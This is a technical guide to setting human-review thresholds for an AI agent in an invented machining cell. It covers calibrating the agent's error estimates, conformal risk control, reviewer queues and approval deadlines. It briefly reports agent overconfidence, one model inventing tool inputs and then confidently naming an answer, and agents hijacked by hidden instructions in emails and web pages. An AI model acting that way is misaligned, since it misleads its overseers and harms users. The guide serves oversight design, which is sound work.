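If managers can't agree on the loss, the plant can calculate the break-even loss, r ÷ (c × p), below which review costs more than it saves. For feed changes this is EUR 625, so managers who disagree about whether a ruined aerospace part costs EUR 10,000 or EUR 40,000 can still agree to review feed changes. For offsets it is EUR 250, which is fairly close to the estimated loss of EUR 400, so it is worth measuring what a wrong offset costs.

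### Rare disasters

An average loss can hide a small chance of a very large one. Suppose most wrong parts orders in the invented cell lose EUR 100, but one in 500 loses EUR 100,000 because a bearing that fits the spindle cannot withstand its speed, fails and destroys the spindle. The average loss is then about EUR 300, as in the inventory.

The agent makes about 50 wrong orders a year, so there is a 90% chance that the first year's records contain no destroyed spindle. Those records would give an average loss of EUR 100 per wrong order and a break-even error rate of 3.75%. Because only 2% of orders are wrong, a plant relying on these figures would stop reviewing orders, even though review pays once the risk of destroying a spindle is included.

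An action with a low average loss can still occasionally cause a large one, so a manufacturing cell could require review of any action that could plausibly lose more than EUR 10,000. Engineers should estimate the worst case from how the machine can fail, because the records may not contain an example yet. Orders for spindle bearings would then go to a supervisor, while orders for coolant seals could go straight to the supplier.

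However, a review doesn't guarantee that the loss stays below the cap. Even if supervisors check every feed change and catch 80% of the wrong ones, seven or eight a year will still get through, at a total cost of about EUR 150,000. The review saves many times what it costs, but the remaining loss may be more than the company will accept. Preventing that loss requires a physical or software limit, such as allowing only speeds that staff have already proved on a test piece.

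### Errors with a common cause

The cell makes five feed or speed changes a day, each with a 3% chance of being wrong. If someone enters the wrong alloy in the job record and the agent uses it for all five parts, the cell could lose EUR 100,000 in a day, compared with an average of EUR 3,000. If the errors were independent, all five changes would be wrong on only about one day in 41 million. A supervisor who relies on the same incorrect record will probably approve all five, so the 80% catch rate doesn't apply in this case.

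An agent may also become overconfident if it treats related evidence as independent confirmation. Shaikh simulated this by giving an agent correlated signals that it treated as independent. Its accuracy was 95.6%, only slightly below the 95.8% in a comparable simulation with independent signals. The correlation was moderate, though, and five readings of the same wrong record contain no more information than one.

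The formula also applies to checking a shared diagnosis, as in the bearing case. If a re-sequencing and a parts order both rest on one diagnosis, an error in it costs EUR 1,800. A ten-minute check that catches 80% of such errors would therefore break even if the diagnosis had about a 0.7% chance of being wrong. Reviewing the two actions separately would take nine minutes and might not catch the error.

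The plant can also cap the total loss that one unchecked record or sensor could cause. In the invented cell, the limit could be one aerospace part, or EUR 20,000. The agent could then change the speed for the first part, but could not change it for the second until someone had tested the metal with a hand-held analyser.

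## Calibrating the agent's estimate of its own errors

In the hypothetical cell, reviewing an offset is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.625% chance of being wrong. A supervisor can't use the agent's average error rate of 1% to decide which of the day's 200 offsets to review. The plant needs a calibrated probability of error for each action, meaning that about 2% of the actions rated 2% likely to be wrong turn out wrong. The probabilities must also tend to be higher for wrong actions than for correct ones. If every offset were given a 1% chance of error, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor couldn't use them to choose among the offsets.

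### Asking the agent

The simplest method is to ask the agent how likely its work is to be correct, but its estimate is usually too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model inspected the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

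| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | How often a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the last column, so the estimates barely separated good work from bad. Estimates made during the work were no better. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, but by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed.

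Telling the second agent to look for bugs made the estimates of success more realistic. But with GPT, they fell almost equally for good and bad work, so the instruction did little to help tell the two apart. With the other two models, the estimates fell more for failed tasks, though with only 100 tasks that difference could be chance.

A plant might instead use the probabilities the software computes internally when it chooses an action. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) reports that this failed for a controller with many options. The probability was spread across so many choices that nearly every run looked doubtful, including the successful ones. An escalation rule based on those probabilities would have sent almost every run to a person.

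### Repeating the request

Another method is to run the same request several times and count how often the answers agree. This is cheap compared with a supervisor's time. In the welding tests by Ajenifujah and colleagues, a question cost between $0.02 and $0.32, depending on the model.

Repeating a question exposes random errors but not systematic ones. When asked for the first weld in a batch that did not come from a new tool, GPT-4.1 named the same wrong weld in all three runs, which would have looked like strong confirmation.

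Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether each software task would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A plant can therefore treat disagreement as a reason to escalate, but agreement is weak evidence that an action is safe.

### Signals from the machine and the log

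Some of the best evidence may come from outside the language model. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) selected automated chest X-ray findings for review based on how much five image classifiers disagreed, how uncertain each one was, and how far the image's brightness and texture differed from those of the training images. A small neural network turned these signals into an error probability for each finding.

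Sensor data could serve the same purpose as the X-ray. If the spindle load in the invented cell normally stays between 38% and 42% during a finishing cut, a load of 48% suggests that the agent is correcting for something unusual. Scatter in recent bore measurements is also useful, much like MAKA's measure of how unsteadily the titanium blades were machined. These signals do not depend on the agent's assessment of its own work, though a dirty probe can still corrupt them.

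The log of tool calls is another source of evidence. In one of the welding trials, OpenAI's o4-mini invented inputs for a tool that accepts none. The software rejected seven of its eight calls, so the model had data for only one weld, yet it named a winner from the whole batch. A simple rule could escalate any answer that follows a rejected call.

### Training a predictor on past outcomes

A separate predictor can learn which combinations of signals have preceded errors. Bachar and colleagues built one that used the probabilities the language model assigned to each possible answer, its stated confidence, and two flags the model could raise, one for lacking evidence and one for cases the moderation policy did not cover. Leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%, so a poor confidence estimate can still be useful alongside other signals.

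With GPT-4o-mini, the predictor sent 148 texts to people, compared with 331 for the best standard measure, at a much lower total cost. On a harder set of videos, it saved nothing for two Qwen models and one Llama model, so a plant would have to test a predictor on its own agent.

Because errors are rare, Bachar and colleagues discarded many correct cases from the training data so that the predictor would not learn to always answer "correct". If the hypothetical cell trained its predictor on 100 wrong offsets and 100 right ones, the error rate in the training data would be 50%, while the real rate is 1%. The plant would then have to calibrate the predictor's scores on offsets with the real proportion of errors.

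Developers can also train the agent itself to estimate its errors. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small Qwen model for stating, at each step, a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a factory, such a score might flag difficult jobs but miss a bad offset in an easy job.

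Hathidara also tried a predictor that used only the run's progress and the output's length. On recorded runs, it matched or beat the trained confidence score in two of three environments. The team running the cell should likewise check whether an elaborate score predicts errors better than the cutting tool's age does.

### Letting the agent decide when to escalate

An agent that estimates its errors well may still escalate at the wrong point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested error estimates and escalation decisions separately in eight models, using recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film ratings. Each model predicted what the person had done, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

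In most runs, the model also received a hint of known accuracy, for example that a lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time. This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning they would escalate most decisions even with a perfect hint. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

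The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% compared with an actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

Next, they told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the best threshold. The table shows how often each model then made the cheaper choice:

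| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked better still. The model trained on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost. It then made the right choice almost every time, even on film ratings, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% across a range of costs, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure. Comparing a probability with a threshold takes one line of code, so a plant can leave that step to software and put its effort into estimating the probability.

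None of these tasks came from a factory, and newer models have replaced all eight. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a more recent test on nine business systems, including one for enterprise resource planning. For each action an agent proposed, a model had to choose whether to execute it, ask a person or refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly about 70–73% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 rarely asked unnecessarily, but it executed more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

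Chen and colleagues also trained a small model for the task. A plant could adjust the model's cut-off so that more decisions go to a person, without retraining it or changing which actions it refuses. Two language models supplied the correct answers for this test, and the researchers settled disagreements. The test therefore measured agreement with these combined judgements, not whether an action later caused a loss. Ajenifujah and colleagues did use factory data, but they measured accuracy and did not measure confidence.

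### Testing and correcting the score

A reliability table compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. Suppose staff in the hypothetical cell measure every bore for 50 working days and learn which of 10,000 offsets were wrong. They then group the offsets by their predicted error probability.

| Stated chance of error | Offsets | Errors expected | Errors found | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
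| 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 3,000 | 6 | 10 | 0.33% |
| 0.5% | 1,200 | 6 | 36 | 3% |
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 44 | 5.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 33 | 100 | 1% |

The predictor ranks the groups correctly but understates the risk in all of them. This matters most in the third row, where the stated risk of 0.5% is below the 0.625% threshold, so the offsets would go through unreviewed although 3% of them are wrong. At 24 such offsets a day, reviewing them would save the cell about EUR 182 daily.

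Expected calibration error summarises the table as the average gap between the stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of actions in each group. Here it is 0.67 percentage points, which is too large for this decision because it exceeds the threshold itself, though it would be an excellent result in most published tests. Scores can also be too coarse. Hathidara's agent stated its confidence in whole percentages, which cannot distinguish a 0.25% chance of error from a 0.6% chance.

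The simplest correction is to replace each stated probability with the observed rate for its group. Two common methods make this correction more smoothly: Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling cut the calibration error found by Kaddour and colleagues from 42 percentage points to 1, but it could not improve the model's weak ability to distinguish successes from failures because the curve keeps the scores in the same order.

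In the cell, the first two groups are both safely below the threshold and the last two are well above it, so the plant can merge them into two:

| Group | Offsets per day | Chance of error | Net result of reviewing them, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 40 | 4% | EUR 432 saved |
| Lower risk | 160 | 0.25% | EUR 192 lost |

Only the 40 risky offsets are worth reviewing. Reviewing them takes the supervisors 80 minutes a day instead of 400 and saves EUR 432, compared with EUR 240 for reviewing all 200. The split is less sharp than in the earlier example, which assumed that the plant could pick out just 20 risky offsets, but the saving is about the same. The 40 would still be worth reviewing if better automatic checks stopped half the errors in each group, because their error rate would be about 2%.

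The plant should test the corrected score on offsets not used to make the correction. Otherwise the score will look good partly because the correction fits chance patterns in the data used to make it.

### What poor calibration costs

Shaikh proves a limit on the cost of bad estimates. If the threshold is set at the break-even point, then

excess cost per action ≤ loss from an error × average gap between the estimated and true probabilities

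The limit is higher away from the break-even point. If the reviewer misses some errors, the relevant loss is only the part that review can prevent, which for an offset is EUR 320 of the EUR 400.

If the agent scored every offset in the invented cell at 1%, it would be wrong by 3 percentage points for the 40 risky offsets and by 0.75 points for the other 160. The average gap is 1.2 points, so the excess cost cannot exceed EUR 3.84 per offset. The actual excess is EUR 0.96 per offset, all from needlessly reviewing the 160. It is below the limit because an error in the estimate adds cost only when it changes the decision.

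That uniform score has an expected calibration error of zero, since 1% of offsets are wrong. Shaikh therefore takes a high value of this measure as proof of a problem, but does not take a low value as proof that the score is good. Shaikh recommends minimising the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. It depends both on how well calibrated the probabilities are and on how well they separate actions that are more likely to be wrong from the rest. In the cell, it falls from 0.0099 for the uniform score to 0.0097 for the two groups. The difference is tiny because errors are rare, so the plant needs thousands of outcomes to detect it.

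A constant bias effectively moves the threshold. If the agent understates every error probability by half a percentage point, a threshold of 0.625% behaves like one of 1.125%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

Errors that look like successes are worse, because no threshold can catch them. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failing cases the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases escalated fell from 47% to 37%. A manager watching only that share might have thought the agent was improving.

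### Choosing a cut-off with conformal risk control

A plant may prefer to limit how often wrong actions go through, whatever the estimated saving. Conformal risk control sets a cut-off for this purpose, and it does not require the scores to be calibrated. The steps are:

1. Choose a tolerated rate of actions that are both wrong and carried out without review.
2. Collect past actions with known outcomes that played no part in training the score.
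3. Score each one, with higher scores for higher risk.
4. Take the highest cut-off that satisfies the following condition:

(wrong actions at or below the cut-off + 1) ÷ (all past actions + 1) ≤ tolerated rate

Actions at or below the cut-off go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next action as if it were wrong, which guards against a sample that happens to contain few errors.

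Suppose the hypothetical cell tolerates a rate of 0.5%, or one unreviewed wrong offset a day, and has 1,000 past offsets, ten of them wrong. The correction lowers the number of wrong offsets that the cut-off could let through from five to four, because (4 + 1) ÷ 1,001 is just under 0.5% and (5 + 1) ÷ 1,001 is above it. Staff sort the offsets by score and set the cut-off just below the fifth wrong one. If 870 offsets lie below that point, the agent can carry out 87% of its offsets without review.

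The guaranteed error rate is a share of all actions, including those that a person reviews. If the agent acted alone on half its offsets, an overall rate of 0.5% could mean that 1% of the unreviewed offsets were wrong. The method also controls the average error rate over many possible samples, so the rate for a particular cut-off may be somewhat higher.

The guarantee also requires a measure of loss that never falls when the cut-off is raised. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the guarantee can otherwise fail almost completely. The number of wrong unreviewed actions meets this condition, since a higher cut-off can only add to it. The error rate among unreviewed actions does not, because a higher cut-off may add many correct actions and lower the rate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that assigns each action the highest loss it would have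 at the chosen cut-off or any lower one. This restores the guarantee but can send more actions to people than necessary.

### CORA on mobile phones

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that operate phone apps. Before each tap or swipe, a trained model scores the risk of that action on the current screen. Conformal risk control sets a cut-off for the score. A second model examines each action that scores above the cut-off and decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or stop.

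The score has to cover the action as well as the screen. A payment screen may have "Cancel" beside "Confirm Transfer", and a model that scored only the screen would rate both buttons the same. The same problem arises in a factory when an agent could enter either a safe or a damaging offset on the same machine at the same moment.

The researchers used separate data to train the models, set the cut-off and test the result. On 150 phone tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm, they compared CORA with an existing agent, AutoGLM:

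| Measure | AutoGLM alone | AutoGLM with an AI critic | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Tasks with the right intervention | 44% | 46% | 80% |
| Needless interventions | 1.6% | 3.9% | 19.2% |

CORA was far better at intervening in the right tasks, but it did not reduce the harm rate. On 150 harmless tasks, it intervened needlessly only 0.42% of the time. These tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them. In a separate trial with 1,075 calibration cases, the system stayed within the chosen 5% limit. A 5% limit would be far too loose for the invented cell, where offsets have an average error rate of 1% even without review.

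### One critical field in an action

An average error rate can be low even when one field of an action is often wrong. Suppose each offset command in the invented cell has ten fields, one of which is the tool number. If the plant tolerates errors in 1% of all fields and every error falls on the tool number, one command in ten could adjust the wrong tool.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in agents that read emails and web pages containing hidden instructions. Fields such as the recipient of a payment made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall error limit of 1% could allow errors in about 8% of that group. In one test with a 10% limit, only 2.9% of all fields were wrong, but every attack on a recipient or similar field succeeded.

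They solve this by giving each type of field its own tolerated error rate and cut-off. At a 1% limit, this kept errors in recipient fields to 0.3% or less with all six models tested. But in a broader comparison, the method blocked or changed 31% of harmless fields, and agents completed only 10% of their tasks when it rejected every suspicious call, against 27% with a single overall limit. Restoring a trusted value in the suspicious field, instead of rejecting the call, raised the completion rate to 25%. In the cell, the software could take the tool number from the job record and let the agent propose only the amount.

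Rare fields also have little data. The lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1 ÷ (number of past cases + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 cases, even if none was wrong. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, a plant needs about 300 cases without an error. Rahman and colleagues had only 91 examples of fields containing passwords or similar credentials, across all the models. They pooled these with other high-risk fields, but the guarantee then covers the group as a whole, not credentials alone.

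### What breaks the guarantee in a plant

Conformal risk control assumes that past and future actions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but this rarely holds for long in a factory.

As tools wear, scores calibrated on fresh tools gradually become less reliable and may understate the risk near the end of a tool's life. Successive offsets on one tool resemble each other, so 1,000 offsets from five tools contain much less information than 1,000 from 200 tools. Li and colleagues kept all the X-rays of one patient in the same part of their data. A plant should do the same with all the offsets from one tool, so that the test includes tools that were not used to calibrate the score.

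A change in materials can be more abrupt, and Rahman and colleagues give a worst-case limit for such shifts. If 10% of the cell's offsets suddenly involved an alloy missing from the calibration data, and the rest stayed the same, the guaranteed rate would rise from 0.5% to as much as 10.5%. Feng and colleagues suggest weighting past cases to match the new mix. If titanium grew from 10% of the work to 30%, each past titanium case would count three times as much. But weighting can't help with an alloy the cell has never cut, so a person should review those offsets until the plant has enough outcomes.

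Model updates are easier to miss, because the supplier decides when to change a hosted model. The plant should record the model version with every action and recalibrate when the version changes.

Outcome records are also incomplete. Once supervisors in the hypothetical cell review only the 40 risky offsets, nobody checks whether the other 160 are right, and their 0.25% error rate becomes out of date. Regularly checking a random sample of unreviewed offsets would keep it current. The records for reviewed offsets can understate errors. If supervisors miss one error in five and the plant counts everything they approved as correct, the 4% error rate will appear as 3.2%. Measurements of the finished bore are a better record than the supervisor's decision.

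The more actions the agent takes each day, the faster the plant can recover from any of these changes. At 200 offsets a day, the cell can collect 1,000 new outcomes in five days by measuring every bore. Feed and speed changes on aerospace parts break even at an error rate of about 0.1%, and collecting 1,000 outcomes for them would take 200 working days. The materials or the model would probably have changed by then. The cell should therefore use a calibrated score to choose among offsets, but have a supervisor review every feed and speed change.

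## Fitting reviews to the reviewers and the pace of the line

With a calibrated score, the invented cell can pick out the 40 offsets a day that are worth reviewing. But the figures behind that choice don't account for waiting time. A request may have to wait for a supervisor, and a machine may stand idle until the answer comes.

### When a wait costs output

A delay reduces output if it stops the bottleneck, the process step whose capacity limits the whole line. The line can often make up time lost at other steps.

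In the invented cell, each of the four machines finishes a housing every four minutes, so together they can supply the assembly line with 60 an hour. If one machine stands idle for 20 minutes while the agent waits for approval, the cell makes five fewer housings. If assembly uses 50 an hour and has 30 in stock, it keeps running, and the cell replaces the five housings within half an hour. If assembly could use more than 60 an hour, the milling machines are the bottleneck and the cell cannot make up the lost output. Each housing is worth EUR 30 more than its material, so the delay costs EUR 150. Buffer stock covers only short delays, and six 20-minute delays close together would use up all 30 housings.

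The plant should compare the total delay with the cycle time, which is how long the machine takes to make one part. A two-minute offset review fits inside a four-minute cycle if the supervisor opens it at once. If the request first waits 14 minutes, the machine could have cut four housings before the supervisor answers. Stopping the machine for that long would cost EUR 120 to prevent an average loss of EUR 12.80, so the review is worthwhile only if the machine keeps cutting with the old offset in the meantime. That offset is about 0.01 mm out, a fifth of what the tolerance allows, so the next four housings should still pass.

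A wrong feed change does harm within seconds of the cut starting, so the supervisor has to approve any change first. This needn't delay the machine if the agent asks early enough. If an aerospace part takes 90 minutes to cut and the agent proposes the change for the next part as soon as the current cut starts, the supervisor has 90 minutes to finish a 15-minute review. If the agent asks only once the next part is clamped in place, the machine sits idle until the review is done.

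### How long a request waits

Requests arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others, so a queue forms even when the reviewer has time to spare. The simplest model is a single-server queue, in which one reviewer handles requests in order of arrival:

mean wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × mean review time

Here u is the share of the reviewer's available time in use. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their mean. With a mean review time of 4.2 minutes, it gives:

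| Share of reviewer time in use | Mean wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 76% | 14 minutes |
| 90% | 38 minutes |
| 95% | 80 minutes |
| 100% or more | Grows without end |

If a reviewer has 360 minutes a day for reviews, raising their workload from 90% to 95% of that time adds only 18 minutes but doubles the wait.

A plant can use Little's law to check the result against its own records. The average number of requests waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If 11 requests arrive an hour and the screen shows 2.5 waiting on average, the average wait is 2.5 ÷ 11 hours, or about 14 minutes. The law holds for almost any queue that is not steadily growing, regardless of the order in which requests are handled.

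### Why faster handling can lengthen the queue

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that an AI tool can reduce the average time per task, which managers often use to judge such tools, while making waits longer. In the paper's model, tasks arrive at random to one team, which either does the work by hand or reviews a draft from an AI. Some errors escape the review and come back to the same team as rework.

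In their example, a manual task takes an hour with little variation. An AI-assisted task takes half an hour to review, but 15% of them come back later and need well over two more hours each. The average is 0.85 hours, so the AI saves 15% of the team's time. Waits depend on variation as well as on the average:

mean wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × mean handling time

In this formula, c is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean, and c = 1 gives the simpler version above. The value of c² is 0.10 for manual work and 1.25 with the AI, because a few repairs with the AI take very long, which holds up everything behind them. At one task every two hours, the mean wait is 33 minutes with manual work and 42 minutes with the AI. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the queue is shorter with the AI, because a manual team would be so busy that any saving in average time matters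 more than the added variation.

The queue is stable only if tasks require less human time than the team has. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the manual team in the example would fall further behind every day, and at least 61% of tasks would have to go through the AI to prevent this. This works only because review and expected rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that the AI will look better than it is if another team has to deal with its errors. In a factory, the milling cell's records might improve while assembly workers lose time dealing with oversized bores.

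These results come from a mathematical model that uses illustrative task times and treats all tasks as alike. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of AI, and a plant can test for it by recording all the human time each action takes, including repairs weeks later.

In the model, the reviewer's best policy is also to check fewer drafts when the queue is long, even if the reviewer is not tired, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one calculation, as risky drafts became more common, the error probability at which a review was worthwhile rose from about 11% to 33%. The worrying consequence is that a reviewer following that policy would approve a draft with a 20% chance of error without checking it when such drafts were most common.

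### What to give up when reviewers are full

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, suggest adjusting the error target automatically. They tested conformal methods on 15 datasets, including credit defaults and failures in the air-pressure systems of Scania trucks. Their lowest-cost method sent 72% of cases to a person on average, and 34% on the truck data. Because this is a heavy workload, they limit the number of deferred cases to what the reviewers can handle. When deferrals would exceed that limit, the system raises the tolerated error rate until few enough cases qualify for review.

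The guarantee still holds, but for a looser target. Reviewing all 40 higher-risk offsets in the invented cell leaves an average of 0.4 wrong offsets a day unreviewed, or 0.2% of all offsets. If the supervisors only had time for a random 20 of the 40, the queue would stay short, but another 0.8 wrong offsets a day would go through, tripling the rate to 0.6%. Singh and colleagues kept the tolerated rate at 10% in all their experiments, so the results don't show how far it might drift in a busy plant.

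The opposite approach is to hold the error target and slow the agent down. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This reduces output, but managers notice lost output and can decide what to do about it, while a loosened error target may go unnoticed for months. In the invented cell, a looser target might be tolerable for offsets, where an error costs EUR 400, but not for feed changes, where an error costs EUR 20,000.

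Pressing reviewers to work faster instead can lower the quality of their reviews. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices that examiners with less time per application search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones. Naito proposes capping the time reviewers spend in each period and carrying unfinished work over to the next. That protects the quality of each review, but the backlog grows without limit if more work keeps arriving than the cap allows. A factory can control how much work arrives more easily than a patent office can, because the requests come from its own agent.

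A plant can give the agent a summary of the review rules so that it makes fewer proposals that need a person. Besanson (2026) proposes *SARC*, an architecture for enforcing rules on agents, and argues that halving the requests can help an overloaded queue more than adding staff. In the invented cell, cutting the daily re-sequencings from 20 to ten would reduce the mean wait from 14 minutes to about six. Software outside the agent still has to enforce the rules.

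### What alarm benchmarks suggest

Process plants have long experience with alarms, which, like review requests, need a person's attention. The main references on alarms are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of that guide.

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles targets for how many alarms an operator should receive. In steady operation, the target is about one every ten minutes. Two is below standard, and more than two is poor. Even during an upset, the target is no more than ten in any ten minutes. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes on average to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover.

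The recommended alarm rates are based more on judgement than on experiments. According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, the limit of 12 alarms an hour is based largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees. Many plants have run far above that limit. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) cites an HSE survey that found about five alarms every ten minutes, or about 30 an hour, and calls for confirmation that the recommended rates are attainable.

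The time needed to handle an alarm also varies. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, contrasts a stopped pump, which an operator can just restart, with a high level in a tank that has three inlets and three outlets. An operator might handle several alarms of the first kind in ten minutes but only a few of the second in an hour. Hollifield also describes a week that averaged an acceptable 138 alarms a day but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. If operators could handle ten alarms every ten minutes, they probably missed 182 during the two floods.

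If supervisors in the invented cell review feed changes, re-sequencings and the higher-risk offsets, they receive 65 requests over six hours of review time. That is about 11 an hour, just under the limit of 12. Adding parts orders would raise the rate to 12.5 an hour, and reviewing everything would raise it to 39. Machine alarms also take supervisors' attention, so there is little room for more requests. The limit comes from large control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to recalibrate it. For a machining cell it is a rough warning, and measured review times are a better guide.

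### Filling 360 minutes a day

The reviews that the escalation rule requires also have to fit into the working day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running software agents, advises teams to convert every escalation rate into an expected number of cases, because a percentage alone doesn't define a policy. In the invented cell, reviewing the riskiest 20% of offsets means 40 reviews a day, which take 80 minutes.

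Suppose each of the two supervisors can spend three hours a shift on reviews, or 360 minutes a day in total. Reviewing every action takes 625 minutes a day, so the backlog would grow by 265 minutes each day. After five days it would reach 1,325 minutes, and a new request would wait nearly four days.

The cell therefore has to choose which actions to review, and it makes sense to rank them by the loss avoided per minute of review. Ranking them by loss per action would leave out review time, which is more than seven times as long for a feed change as for an offset.

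| Action (all figures invented) | Loss avoided per review | Minutes per review | Loss avoided per minute | Minutes per day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed or speed change, aerospace part | EUR 480 | 15 | EUR 32 | 75 | 75 |
| Job re-sequencing | EUR 60 | 6 | EUR 10 | 120 | 195 |
| Higher-risk offset | EUR 12.80 | 2 | EUR 6.40 | 80 | 275 |
| Spare-part order | EUR 4.80 | 3 | EUR 1.60 | 30 | 305 |
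| Lower-risk offset | EUR 0.80 | 2 | EUR 0.40 | 320 | 625 |

The first three take 275 minutes, or 76% of the available time, with a mean wait of about 14 minutes. They prevent 96% of the loss that reviewing everything would prevent, in 44% of the time.

Reviews of parts orders would still fit, since 305 minutes is less than 360, and each review saves slightly more than the EUR 1 a minute that the supervisor costs. But they would raise the mean wait for everything else in the queue to about 23 minutes, and losing a single EUR 30 housing to the extra wait would wipe out the EUR 18 a day that the reviews save after labour. The reviews would also no longer cover their cost if automatic checks caught half the wrong orders. The cell should leave parts orders out of review, apart from the rare order for a spindle bearing, which always goes to a supervisor.

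The mean wait of 14 minutes applies if each supervisor reviews in one three-hour block and the cell runs its risky work during that block. If the supervisor instead spreads the three hours evenly over an eight-hour shift, each minute of review takes 2.7 minutes of the shift, and the mean wait rises to about 36 minutes. About 1.15 wrong actions a day still get through under this plan, and if each took half an hour of review time to correct, the mean wait would roughly double, from 14 to 30 minutes. The plant should either keep some of the 360 minutes in reserve or have someone else correct the errors.

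The supervisor doesn't have to do the most valuable reviews first. Reviews of feed changes are worth the most per minute, but the agent can request them 90 minutes ahead, while an offset affects housings that the machine is cutting now. If the supervisor always takes offsets first, then re-sequencings, then feed changes, the mean waits are about four, eight and 27 minutes, assuming each type takes the same time to review every time. The average feed change still finishes review after 42 minutes, well before the next part starts.

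### When nobody answers

Every approval request needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each request a deadline and applies a safe default after it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose between ending the action and holding it. Neither choice is safe for every machine, because a process may keep changing while the request is pending.

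Besanson takes a firmer line, arguing that the software should treat an action as denied if nobody can answer before the cost of undoing it begins to grow. Letting it go ahead would turn human oversight into a formality whenever the reviewers were busy. In Besanson's example, a purchase order of EUR 50,000 or more is denied if no manager responds within 600 seconds. That is reasonable for a purchase, since the buyer can usually place the order an hour later.

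A ten-minute deadline would be too short for the invented cell. If the supervisors took requests in order of arrival, about 44% would still be unopened after ten minutes, and the software would refuse them whether they were right or wrong. The agent might then resubmit them and lengthen the queue. The plant should base the deadline on the waits it measures. In the invented cell, where the average wait is 14 minutes, about one request in 20 would wait more than 49 minutes.

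What happens at the deadline should depend on the harm of waiting. There are three reasonable defaults:

- **Hold** if waiting costs little or the wrong action can't be undone. A new schedule can wait, and so can an aerospace part in a metal for which the cell has no proven cutting speed.
- **Revert to the last safe setting** if the machine can carry on without the change. It can keep cutting housings with the last approved offset, but only for a limited number, because the tool continues to wear.
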